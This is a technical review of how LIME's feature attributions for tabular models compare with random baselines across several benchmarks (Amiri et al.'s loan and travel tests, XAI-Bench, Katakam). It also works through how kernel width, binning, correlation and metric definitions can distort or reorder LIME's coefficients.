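The Distance result is uncertain because its units are unclear. It is about a tenth of chance if the row is in percent, and almost ten times chance if 2.88 is a misprint for 0.288. 2.88 can't be a percentage while 0.08 is a proportion, because LIME can't get the whole order right more often than it gets the second feature right. The percentage reading is the simplest, but it makes the Distance scores the same as the Time scores after rounding. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have entered the same results twice in different units. If someone did, one of the two datasets, possibly Time, has no published order scores.

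Two of the researchers, Rosina Weber and Prateek Goel, returned to the problem of evaluation in a later article, *XAI is in trouble* (Weber, Johs and colleagues, 2024). It lists "limited and inconsistent evaluations" among four problems with research on explainable AI. Neither its abstract nor Drexel University's short notice about it, *Professor Rosina Weber and Co-Authors’ Call to Action*, mentions LIME or random attributions, so it is unclear from them whether the article itself compares LIME with random assignment. The 2020 paper does not make that comparison.

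### Why a consistent order can score almost zero

An order that is only slightly wrong can miss on every row, so the low Time score is not evidence that LIME's ranking is backwards. If the reference and LIME each gave one fixed order for all rows, 23 of LIME's 24 possible orders would score zero.

The second-feature score adds less than it seems to, because LIME would never get the second feature right if it consistently swapped it with the first or third. Amiri and colleagues didn't report a rank correlation, which would have shown how closely LIME's order matched the formula's.

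The 100 runs don't help much either. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the rankings from two LIME runs on the same inputs had a rank correlation of 0.944. If LIME's order on Time is similarly stable, the extra runs mostly repeat the same disagreement.

### Loan with 5, 25 and 50 altered copies

Loan has only three features, so its two scores reveal more. If the second feature is in the right place, the order is either fully correct or fully reversed. The reversed share is therefore the second-feature score minus the whole-order score. Amiri and colleagues also ran Loan with 5 and 50 copies, and the same subtraction works there:

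| Altered copies | Closeness | Second feature correct | Whole order correct | Fully reversed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Chance | not known | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With 50 copies, LIME reversed the reference order slightly more often than it matched it. With only 54 rows, none of these differences from chance is convincing. If LIME gave the same order in every run, whole-order scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of 0.05. LIME's order probably varied between runs, which would make that figure smaller, but applicants whose sets of similar rows overlap aren't fully independent evidence.

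LIME was run with only 25 copies here, while the default for tables is 5,000. With 25 copies and default bins of equal size, about six copies match the applicant on any one feature, and LIME compares their outputs with those of the other 19. If the outputs are near 0 or 1 and evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average outputs is about 0.23, compared with 0.016 for 5,000 copies. Noise on this scale can easily reorder three coefficients, and it pulls the score toward chance, which is where the Loan score is.

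The best scores came with five copies, but Amiri and colleagues found that zeros in the reference had inflated them. With so few copies, the reference coefficient was exactly zero for 18 of the 54 applicants on employment (33 percent), 23 on credit score (43 percent) and 27 on debt (50 percent). The paper prints the first two percentages as 18 and 23. A coefficient is zero if all five copies have the same value for that feature or the same outcome. LIME's coefficients were rarely zero.

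The zeros mainly affect the closeness score, which is 1 minus the distance between LIME's coefficients and the reference coefficients, with distances rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A coefficient is usually closer to zero than to another coefficient that could have either sign. Zeros also create ties in the reference order, which a sorting program breaks by an arbitrary rule, such as column order.

Amiri and colleagues rescaled the distances behind their closeness scores separately for each dataset, using its smallest and largest values. A single extreme explanation among 50,000 can therefore make all the others look close, which makes average scores hard to compare across datasets. The average rises from 0.47 on Loan to 0.76 on Time and 0.82 on Distance, and they initially took this as a sign that more copies improve explanations. Within Loan, however, closeness fell as the number of copies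 rose.

With 50 copies, the reference uses 50 of the 54 rows for every applicant. Unless it gives similar rows much more weight, it is nearly the same for everyone and is hardly a local explanation.

### Similarity, units and signs

Amiri and colleagues describe LIME as choosing the closest copies by cosine similarity, and they chose the reference rows the same way. The official software uses Euclidean distance for tables by default and includes all the copies in the fit. Cosine similarity is a poor choice for the Loan data because it compares only the proportions between values. An unemployed applicant with values (2, 1, 1) and an applicant with one to three years in a job and values (4, 2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1, as if they were identical. The formula gives the unemployed applicant a score of 16 and rejects them, but gives the other a score of 44 and accepts them. If credit and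 debt are both 0, cosine similarity can't tell any of the four employment levels apart.

Units could explain why Time scored so much worse than Loan. If the reference fit used the raw feature values, its coefficients are slopes, whose size depends on the unit. For example, switching speed from kilometres per hour to metres per second makes its slope 3.6 times as large. LIME's default coefficients compare bins, so the unit doesn't affect them. Features on very different scales could therefore give the reference almost the same order for every row, with little relation to LIME's order. The effect would be smaller for Loan because all its features cover four consecutive whole numbers. This is a conjecture, because Amiri and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the features or binned the reference rows.

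Binning can also change the sign of a coefficient. More debt lowers the chance of a loan, so a slope for debt is negative. But for someone with very little debt, LIME's coefficient is positive, because it compares having low debt with having more. Amiri and colleagues treat the feature with the highest coefficient as the most important. If they sorted signed values, debt could rank last in the reference and first in LIME. Sorting by absolute size, as LIME's software does, would remove the effect of the difference in sign but not of the difference in units.

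The choice of class also matters, because Time has seven classes and LIME explains class 1 by default for tables as well as text. The paper doesn't say which class LIME explained, or whether the reference fit predicted a class, the formula's value or the network's output. Its data and code are public, so someone could check these details and score random rankings alongside LIME's.

### Did LIME need to know the allowed values?

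Amiri and colleagues attribute the poor Loan results to LIME not being given the possible feature values. They reason that if LIME had been given the range and precision of each feature, its copies would all have been real applicants. With 50 copies, it would then have used 50 of the 54 rows, as the reference did.

This is probably part of the explanation, because the network never trained on values between the whole numbers, but it can't be all of it. LIME draws each copy independently, so combinations can repeat. If all 64 were equally likely, 50 draws would cover only about 35 of them, including five or six of the ten that Amiri and colleagues removed. LIME would need information about which combinations are realistic as well as which values each feature can take.

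According to the LIME documentation, if the user declares a feature categorical, LIME draws its values from those in the training data. Amiri and colleagues don't report trying this on Loan, so they didn't test their diagnosis. Even with this setting, LIME would compare "same value as this applicant" with "any other value", which could still rank the features differently from a reference based on slopes.

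### A later test that took its reference from the formula

A newer test used the equations more directly. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained neural networks on three kinds of artificial data with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. For the linear data, a feature's reference importance was its weight in the equation times its distance from the average, ignoring the sign. For the other two, Katakam replaced the weight with the slope of the true equation at that row. LIME used 1,000 copies. Katakam didn't score random attributions either, but their expected scores are easy to calculate:

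| | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of top features found, LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Importance given to irrelevant features, LIME (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Chance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

LIME beat chance in all nine comparisons, so the use of neural networks and tabular data doesn't by itself explain the scores on Loan and Time. Its lead over chance was small on the interaction data, where the outcome depends on products of features. On both non-linear datasets, LIME came last of the five methods, one of which was Katakam's.

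The non-linear scores may make LIME look worse than it is. Each class depends on only two to four features, but Katakam counted matches among the top five or six. Features tied at zero importance fill the remaining places in the reference, so even a perfect method would miss some of them. The best score by any method on these two datasets was 0.521.

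## XAI-Bench: one method, five metrics, different verdicts

The tests described so far differ in model, data and scoring, so it is hard to tell which of the three lowered LIME's score. XAI-Bench, a benchmark that Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, can change one at a time. It scores the same attributions on five metrics and includes random attributions for comparison. On one neural network, LIME scored far better than random attributions on two metrics and somewhat better on two more, and it matched them on the fifth.

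### Data with a known distribution

The metrics depend on how a model's output changes when a feature is missing. Liu and colleagues average the output over the missing feature's likely values given the features still known, as one version of SHAP does. With real data, one can only estimate which values are likely, sometimes very badly, so they generated their own data, mostly from a multivariate normal distribution, where an exact formula gives the likely values. For example, if two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, and one of them is 2, the other averages 1.

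In the main experiments every pair of features has the same correlation, ρ. The dataset behind the best-known results has five features and an outcome of

$$y = \sin x_1 + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$$

rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The fifth feature has no effect. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 rows and explained 100 others. The metrics check attributions against the network's own outputs, not against the equation, so a badly trained network doesn't count against LIME as it could in the loan and travel tests.

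The random explainer draws every weight from a standard normal distribution.

### How the five metrics work

Below, w_i is the weight an attribution gives to feature i, d is the number of features, and E[f | x_S] is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known.

The *faithfulness correlation* removes one feature at a time and puts it back before removing the next. It is the Pearson correlation between the weights and the sizes of the resulting changes:

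$$\text{corr}_i\Big(\big|E[f \mid x_{\text{all but } i}] - f(x)\big|,\ w_i\Big)$$

*Monotonicity* starts with no features known and adds them one by one, the most important first. Let δ_i be the change in the average output when the i-th feature in the ranking joins. The score is a share of neighbouring pairs:

$$\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\delta_i| \le |\delta_{i+1}|\,\big]$$

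This formula gives higher scores to rankings in which each feature causes a larger change than the one before, although the most important feature should normally cause the largest change. The paper's text introducing the formula describes the opposite, a score based on the pairs in which the earlier feature has the greater effect. For a model that adds up independent features, a perfect ranking scores 1 under that description and 0 under the formula.

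*ROAR* (remove and retrain) replaces the most important features of every row with their expected values, trains a new model on the result, and repeats this with more features removed. Retraining avoids testing a model on kinds of input that were absent from its training data. It also takes a lot of computation, because the explainer has to process the whole training set first. The main text of the paper describes the score as the area under a curve, while the appendix defines it as a share of steps, like monotonicity. Liu and colleagues treat higher scores as better. Mumuni and Mumuni report that ROAR can rank methods inconsistently depending on whether the most or the least relevant features are removed first.

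The *Shapley correlation* compares the weights with the true Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$v_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big(E[f \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}] - E[f \mid x_S]\Big)$$

The sum has a term for every subset of the other features, so the number of terms doubles with each new feature. Some theorems discussed later are relevant to whether Shapley values are a good reference.

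*Infidelity* treats the weights as a prediction. It changes the input by a random amount I and compares the change in output that the weights predict with the actual one. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), who compare such metrics in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, it is

$$E_I\Big[\big(w \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

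and lower is better.

Random weights score 0 on average on the two correlation metrics. The other three metrics have no fixed chance level, so the random explainer's score has to serve as their baseline.

### LIME against random weights

For the neural network with ρ = 0.5, Liu and colleagues report these means and standard deviations over repeated trials:

| Metric | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|
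| Faithfulness correlation | 0.524 ± 0.060 | 0.002 ± 0.034 |
| Monotonicity | 0.517 ± 0.022 | 0.525 ± 0.017 |
| ROAR | 0.432 ± 0.051 | 0.380 ± 0.051 |
| Shapley correlation | 0.711 ± 0.032 | 0.004 ± 0.049 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.053 ± 0.016 | 0.114 ± 0.058 |

LIME scores below random on monotonicity, but only by 0.008, less than half the standard deviation of either score. The main text reports ten trials and the appendix reports three. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.009 with ten trials and 0.016 with three. The gap is smaller than both, so LIME's score is statistically indistinguishable from random.

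The number of trials matters more for ROAR and infidelity than for the two correlations, whose results are clear with either three or ten trials. With ten, LIME leads random by 2.3 standard errors on ROAR and 3.2 on infidelity. With three, those leads shrink to 1.2 and 1.8, which would be weak evidence.

Beating random weights on infidelity is also easier than it looks, because the metric depends on the size of the weights as well as their order. Suppose a linear model has five independent features and an output variance of 1, and the metric adds independent noise of equal variance to each feature. An attribution of five zeros would average one sixth the infidelity of random standard normal weights, despite containing no information. L2X, which trains a separate network to pick out informative features, shows a similar pattern. Its faithfulness correlation was 0.000 and its Shapley correlation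 −0.014, yet its infidelity of 0.025 was less than half of LIME's. Liu and colleagues had rescaled L2X's weights to add up to 1, which keeps them small.

XAI-Bench also includes synthetic versions of two real datasets, wine quality (11 features) and forest fires (12 features). The synthetic features are normally distributed, with covariances measured from the real data. The synthetic wines' quality ratings come from the most similar real wines. The model was a decision tree in both cases.

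| Metric | Wine: LIME | Wine: random | Fires: LIME | Fires: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.368 ± 0.031 | −0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.022 ± 0.034 |
| Monotonicity | 0.547 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.008 | 0.598 ± 0.002 | 0.537 ± 0.020 |
| ROAR | 0.738 ± 0.026 | 0.698 ± 0.031 | 0.616 ± 0.008 | 0.575 ± 0.002 |
| Shapley correlation | 0.745 ± 0.015 | 0.004 ± 0.013 | 0.779 ± 0.027 | 0.012 ± 0.060 |
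| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.234 ± 0.126 | 0.353 ± 0.174 | 0.077 ± 0.075 | 0.207 ± 0.125 |

Here LIME has the better average on all five metrics, including monotonicity, where the gaps exceed the standard deviations. So LIME is ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the two tables, and the one it loses is too close to call. (If the code follows the printed monotonicity formula, though, the higher scores on wine and fires may be nothing to LIME's credit.)

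It is less certain than the paper suggests that the simulated data closely resemble the real data. For the wine dataset, Liu and colleagues compared explanations of models trained on real and on simulated data, and took the small squared differences, at most 0.047 for LIME, as a sign of a good match. The random explainer's figure was 1.988, but two independent standard normal numbers have an expected squared difference of 2, so that figure only reflects the size of the random weights. Explanations with small weights will look similar on this measure however they rank the features.

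### A ranking that passes one metric and fails another

For example, a model might multiply three independent features, a × b × c, each with an average of 1. The row to explain has a = 4, b = 3 and c = 2, so the output is 24. Without a, the average output is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6, a drop of 18. The same calculation gives a drop of 16 for b and 12 for c.

| Feature | Drop when removed alone | Rise when added in the order a, b, c | Shapley value |
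|---|---|---|---|
| a | 18 | 3 (from 1 to 4) | 9.5 |
| b | 16 | 8 (from 4 to 12) | 8 |
| c | 12 | 12 (from 12 to 24) | 5.5 |

An attribution of 18, 16 and 12 has a faithfulness correlation of 1, and the Shapley values give the same order. Under the paper's verbal description of monotonicity, this ranking scores 0 because each step is larger than the one before. The other five possible rankings also score 0, because later features multiply a larger number, so the steps grow in every order. Swapping the weights of a and c drops the faithfulness correlation to −0.93 but leaves monotonicity at 0. Under the printed formula, all six rankings score 1, so neither version of monotonicity can distinguish the best ranking from the worst for this model and row.

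Signs can cause a similar conflict. Suppose the model is 3a + 2b − 4c, with independent features that average 0, and the row is (1, 1, 1). The Shapley values are 3, 2 and −4, so an attribution with those weights has a Shapley correlation of 1. But the faithfulness formula compares the signed weights with the *sizes* of the changes, which are 3, 2 and 4, so the same attribution scores −0.79, far below chance. Taking absolute values of the weights would raise the score to 1. The paper's formula doesn't include this step, so a user of the metric should check whether the code does.

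Evaluation libraries also define monotonicity differently. BEExAI cites Liu and colleagues for its monotonicity metric, but it compares signed changes in the remaining gap to the full prediction. Those changes are negative while the gap closes, so the same "≤" now rewards large steps first, as it should. BEExAI also fills in zeros by default and averages over all rows before it compares steps. A third library, AIX360, adds features from the least to the most important and returns "true" if the model's performance rises throughout, according to its *Metrics* documentation. Every ranking, even a random one, passes that test if the model adds up features that all raise its output.

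### When a metric suits a method's construction

The breakDown method splits a prediction into parts by repeatedly choosing the feature with the greatest effect on the output. On the neural network with ρ = 0.5, it had the best monotonicity score, 0.562 ± 0.021. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the method and the metric, since both go through features in sequence and look at the effect of each step. But breakDown also had the worst Shapley correlation, −0.127 ± 0.066, which is below random. Whether it ranks first or last therefore depends on which of these two metrics is used.

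The resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score, however. On the simulated wine data, breakDown fell below random on monotonicity too (0.493 against 0.529).

SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, has a similar advantage on the Shapley correlation because it was built to approximate the same quantity. It had the highest score on that metric for the wine data, 0.945. On ROAR it scored 0.549 ± 0.031, while random weights scored 0.698 ± 0.031. That is a much clearer case of scoring below chance than any LIME result in these tables. One reason may be that a retrained model can recover a removed feature from others correlated with it. Liu and colleagues warn that ROAR may be inaccurate when features are correlated.

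*IG2* (2024) reports a later run of the benchmark in which the metrics again disagreed. Kernel SHAP had a Shapley correlation of 0.901 but a monotonicity of 0.435, slightly below the 0.458 of random weights. The article gives no standard deviations, so the monotonicity gap may be noise. Random weights scored between 0.525 and 0.537 in the experiments above, so a monotonicity of 0.5 would be better than random in *IG2* but worse than random in those experiments.

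Disagreement of this kind is common. Sarpong and Commey cite tests in which the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another, and conclude that no single metric should be authoritative. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreement can arise in a very simple model with four features. One of their attributions exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0, but it ranks last of three on two other metrics, one that removes the top two features together and one that keeps only those two. Because the features interact, the two with the largest individual effects aren't the best pair.

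They argue that such metrics test different claims about the model, and that which claim matters has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance gives two acceptable ways to find those reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person.

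### What correlation does to LIME's score

Most methods became less faithful as the features became more correlated. On the linear dataset, most scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. At ρ = 0.99, LIME's score had fallen by up to about 90 percent. A drop of that size from 0.9 would leave 0.09, close to the chance level of 0.

Part of the loss comes from the rows LIME uses. At ρ = 0.99 the five values in a real row are almost equal, so they usually fall in the same quartile or in neighbouring ones. LIME draws each feature independently, and under its default settings only one copy in 256 has all five features in the same quartile. The training data contains almost nothing like the other copies, so the network's outputs on them are largely unreliable.

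The metric also uses much smaller changes than LIME does. It replaces a feature with its expected value given the other four. This typically moves the feature by one standard deviation when the features are independent, but by 0.77 at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.11 at ρ = 0.99. LIME's two middle bins are each 0.67 standard deviations wide, so a move of 0.11 will often stay within one bin, and LIME's coefficient doesn't capture changes within a bin.

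LIME can even lose points for describing the model correctly. Suppose a model's output is simply a, and a second feature b, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.5 with a. Both have mean 0, and both equal 2 in the row to explain. Knowing b alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so the Shapley values in XAI-Bench are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b. LIME varies b independently of a and gives b a coefficient of about zero. That is the right answer if the question is what the model uses. (Suppressor variables raise the reverse problem, because a model uses them although they are unrelated to the outcome.)

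Liu and colleagues acknowledge this choice, and their software also offers a version of the metrics that fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. They recommend this version for questions about the model, such as why it rejected a loan, and the default version for questions about the data, such as which genes are behind the response to a drug. The version that assumes independence is closer to how LIME works. The choice also affects other benchmarks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features.

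Agreement between LIME and SHAP helps little here, because two methods that treat correlated features the same way can agree and still both differ from the reference. In a stress test in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), the two stayed strongly aligned at every level of correlation. The article attributes this to both methods splitting credit among correlated features.

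Correlation doesn't always hurt LIME. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) reports how often several methods identified a "switch" feature, which decides which of two rules produces the outcome. LIME found it in 17.9 percent of cases with independent features, 67.5 percent at a correlation of 0.7, and 93.6 percent at 0.8. These figures average single runs on three datasets, so the exact values are uncertain, but the increase is large. LIME possibly improves because a switch has little effect of its own when the features are independent, so a linear surrogate misses it. A model trained on correlated data may use the switch in place of other features, which would give it a direct effect that LIME can detect.

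### Correlation, dimension and repeated seeds in 2026

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) presented a study of five methods on XAI-Bench at a conference in July 2026. According to their abstract, feature correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method. Like LIME, MAPLE fits local models, but it selects relevant training rows for them, and it outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. This fits the 2021 results, in which MAPLE's faithfulness stayed fairly stable as correlation rose on two of the three datasets shown.

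They also found that scores fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention a random baseline, so LIME's scores could have stayed well above chance or fallen below it. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. At ten features, a full Shapley calculation already involves 1,024 subsets per row.

Real datasets often have many more features than that. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and simple feature removal on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They concluded that dataset complexity and feature distribution seemed to matter most for explanation quality, and that accurate predictions did not always come with better explanations.

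Alkhonini and Fkih add that a robust evaluation needs several random seeds. The 2021 monotonicity scores are an example, because a single trial could easily have put LIME ahead of random or behind it. The code page of *XAI-Bench* lists the seed and the correlation as settings, so anyone can repeat that comparison with more trials and check the direction of the monotonicity inequality.

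## Known functions: how kernel width can hide or reorder features

LIME's mistakes are hard to trace with a trained model, because errors can come from the model, the altered copies of the input or the reference attribution. If a simple known function replaces the model, we can calculate the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. These values contain no sampling noise, so any remaining error comes from the method and its settings, some of which put two features in the wrong order every time.

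### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limit for tables with the default binning. They assume that the model's output is bounded, that the row lies within the range of the training data, and that LIME uses neither a ridge penalty nor feature selection. Their formula is long, but it simplifies to a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = E_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - E_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

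Here E_π is an average that weights each copy by the kernel. The coefficient of feature j is the average output over copies that share the row's bin on that feature, minus the average over copies that don't. In the loan example from the first section, copies that match on income average 0.70 and the others 0.23, which gives the coefficient of 0.47.

A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. The kernel width has no effect if the model is additive, meaning it sums a separate function of each feature. The default kernel gives the same weight to every bin other than the row's own, so the weights cancel out.

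With the default bins, the width therefore affects the coefficients only when features interact. Income and debt interact in the loan example, and their coefficients rise from 0.45 and 0.15 at a very large width to 0.60 and 0.30 as the width approaches zero. A coefficient can even change sign. Suppose the output is 0.5 for copies that match on both features, 0.9 for income only, 0.6 for debt only and 0.1 for neither. The coefficient of income is 0.49 at the default width, falls to zero at a width of about 0.4, and approaches −0.1 as the width shrinks further. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this kind of sign change in a model trained on wine data, and they recommend large widths partly for this reason.

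For a linear model, each LIME coefficient equals the model's slope for that feature times a multiplier, which is the feature's average value in the row's bin minus its average over the other bins. Each coefficient is therefore proportional to the gradient for its feature, but each feature has its own multiplier, which can be zero or negative.

If a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and split into five bins, a row with the value 50 falls in a bin that averages 50. The other four bins together also average 50, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten evenly spread features. The coefficients were clear with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five. Changing the kernel width can't restore them. Four bins have a different problem, because the coefficient is −16.7 times the slope for a row at 49 and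 +16.7 times the slope for a row at 51.

### A feature that disappears at one kernel width

An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers a version of LIME in which the kernel width matters even for linear models. This version keeps the quartile bins but weights each copy by its actual distance from the row, whereas the software counts mismatched bins. The analysis also assumes a linear model, no penalty, and copies drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread for every feature.

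They tested the result on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that have no effect. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. LIME found the two features that matter, but the coefficient of x₁ was nearly three times as large in magnitude as that of x₂, although the function is equally steep in both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished, while that of x₁ stayed clearly non-zero.

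This happens because the weighted copies follow a normal distribution centred somewhere between the training mean and the row, and a narrower kernel moves the centre toward the row. If the centre falls exactly in the middle of the row's bin, the copies above the bin balance those below it, so the average outside the bin equals the average inside and the coefficient is zero.

For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67, with its midpoint at 0.34. For a row with the value 0.43, the weighted centre is 0.43 / (1 + ν²), which equals 0.34 when the kernel width ν is 0.53. At narrower widths the centre is above the midpoint, and the coefficient has the opposite sign to the slope. This can only happen to values in the two middle bins, in the half of each bin farther from the mean. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of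 the coefficients.

### A cubic function in the wrong order

Without bins, LIME fits ordinary slopes, which should be easier to compare with a gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a version with no bins, no kernel weights and no penalty, which draws its copies from a normal distribution centred on the row. They proved that with many copies its slopes equal the model's average gradient over that distribution. An average gradient can differ a lot from the gradient at the row, as the following function shows:

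$$f(x) = x_1^3 - 3x_1 + x_2$$

Suppose the row is at the origin and all features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gradient there is −3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so a gradient-based reference attribution ranks x₁ first.

LIME draws its copies from the same standard normal distribution and weights them with the kernel. For each feature, the density is proportional to exp(−x²/2) and the weight to exp(−x²/2ν²). Their product is again a normal curve, with variance

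$$s^2 = \frac{\nu^2}{1+\nu^2}$$

The weighted fit therefore gives the same slopes as an unweighted fit to copies with this smaller variance. The features are independent, so each slope is the covariance of the output with that feature, divided by the feature's variance. For a normal distribution with mean 0, the average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴. This gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3s^4 - 3s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 3 = \frac{-3}{1+\nu^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = 1$$

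A very narrow kernel would recover the true −3. But the default width is 0.75 × √d, which grows with the total number of features d, including those the function ignores:

| Features in total | Default width | Slope of x₁ | Slope of x₂ | Order | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | −1.41 | 1 | right | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.30 | −1.12 | 1 | right | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −0.92 | 1 | wrong | 0.39 |
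| 10 | 2.37 | −0.45 | 1 | wrong | 0.22 |
| 20 | 3.35 | −0.24 | 1 | wrong | 0.17 |

When there are four or more features, LIME with unlimited copies always ranks x₂ above x₁, which is the wrong order. A coin flip would get the order right half the time, so LIME does worse than chance on this comparison even without noise. The only change in setup from the second row of the table to the third is one added feature that the function doesn't use.

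The same ranking would pass other tests, such as whether LIME finds the features that matter. The unused features all get a slope of zero, so LIME's top two are the two that matter. With ten features, a random top two would include 20 percent of the features that matter on average.

The function falls steeply between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 but rises outside that range, and a wide kernel averages the two. Over the whole distribution they cancel, so the average slope is exactly zero, and LIME's answer is correct as a measure of that average. But x₁ is still important, because it accounts for six sevenths of the variance in the output. The low R² is a useful warning here, but it doesn't show where between 0.49 and 0.39 the feature order becomes wrong.

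LIME's explanations can be worse for rows far from the mean, because without binning it centres its copies on the training mean by default. With ten features and the default width, the weighted copies of a row at x₁ = 2 are centred at about x₁ = 0.3. The true slope at that row is 9, but LIME's slope is −0.18. If the user centres the copies on the row, LIME's slope becomes 11.5.

Turning the default bins back on corrects the feature order at the origin. A row just above the origin gets coefficients of about −1.2 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂ at any kernel width, because the function is additive. The problem in the cubic example therefore applies to LIME without bins. With bins, a wide kernel causes similar problems when features interact, as a later example shows.

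### Why a very narrow kernel fails too

Narrowing the kernel to fix this can leave LIME with nothing to fit. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on the Wine dataset, with binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The ranking of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. For the two rows they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most 60 percent of the variation in the forest's output.

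They traced the zeros to the weights. LIME draws its copies without regard to the kernel width, so at a width of 0.1 almost all the weight was on the row itself. A single point can't determine any slopes, so the surrogate became a constant.

Garreau and von Luxburg write in their later paper that the coefficients approach zero as the width does, even without a penalty. That can't be true in general, because the same paper proves that the width has no effect when the model is linear. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a different limit for features that are either present or absent. Without a penalty, each LIME coefficient approaches the change in output when its feature alone is removed. In the loan example, these changes are the 0.60 and 0.30 given above. The collapse to zero therefore comes from the penalty and the shortage of nearby copies.

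The cubic function shows how the two combine. The next table assumes ten features, no bins, 5,000 copies and the default ridge penalty of 1. "Effective copies" means the number of equally weighted copies that would give about the same precision. The last two columns leave out sampling noise.

| Kernel width | Slope of x₁ without penalty | Effective copies | Slope of x₁ with penalty | Slope of x₂ with penalty |
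|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | −0.45 | 4,460 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 1,190 | −1.48 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −2.40 | 30 | −0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | −2.75 | about 1 | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | −2.97 | about 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A width of 1 works well here. At 0.5, the 5,000 copies have a total weight of only 1.6, so a penalty that normally makes no difference removes three quarters of each slope. The penalty shrinks both slopes by the same factor, which keeps their order, but with only 30 effective copies the estimates are very noisy. At 0.3, almost nothing remains of either slope to rank.

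Nearby samples are also scarce when LIME sorts feature values into bins. With ten features and four bins each, only about one perturbed copy in 34,000 matches the row being explained on nine or more features, so a sample of 5,000 usually contains none.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give a more extreme example for an image with 20 segments and a kernel width of 0.25. A copy with half its segments painted over gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with only one painted over gets about 10⁻⁷. These figures assume the distance depends on the number of changed segments. With the official software's cosine distance, the half-painted copy gets a weight of 0.50, so the example doesn't describe the default settings.

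The number of features may also explain a disagreement about how the width affects the fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that R² falls steadily as the kernel gets wider, while the stability of the explanations rises. Gaudel and colleagues found no such relationship, and their fit broke down at small widths. But the *OptiLIME* experiment used a toy dataset with a single feature. With one standard normal feature and a width of 0.1, about 700 of 5,000 copies are still effective, which is plenty for fitting the surrogate.

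### Drawing the copies closer to the row

S-LIME (Smoothed LIME) avoids the shortage by drawing copies near the row and weighting them equally. For tables, it adds normal noise whose standard deviation replaces the kernel width. For images, it fades each segment partly toward black. As the spread shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient. On the cubic function, a spread of 0.5 would give slopes of −2.25 and 1, with all 5,000 copies given full weight.

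Gaudel and colleagues tested both fit and feature selection. For each method, they chose the width with the best average R², then measured how many of the features used by a readable classifier appeared in the explanation.

| Classifier and data | Recall, LIME | Recall, S-LIME | R², LIME | R², S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Diabetes | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, Compas | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
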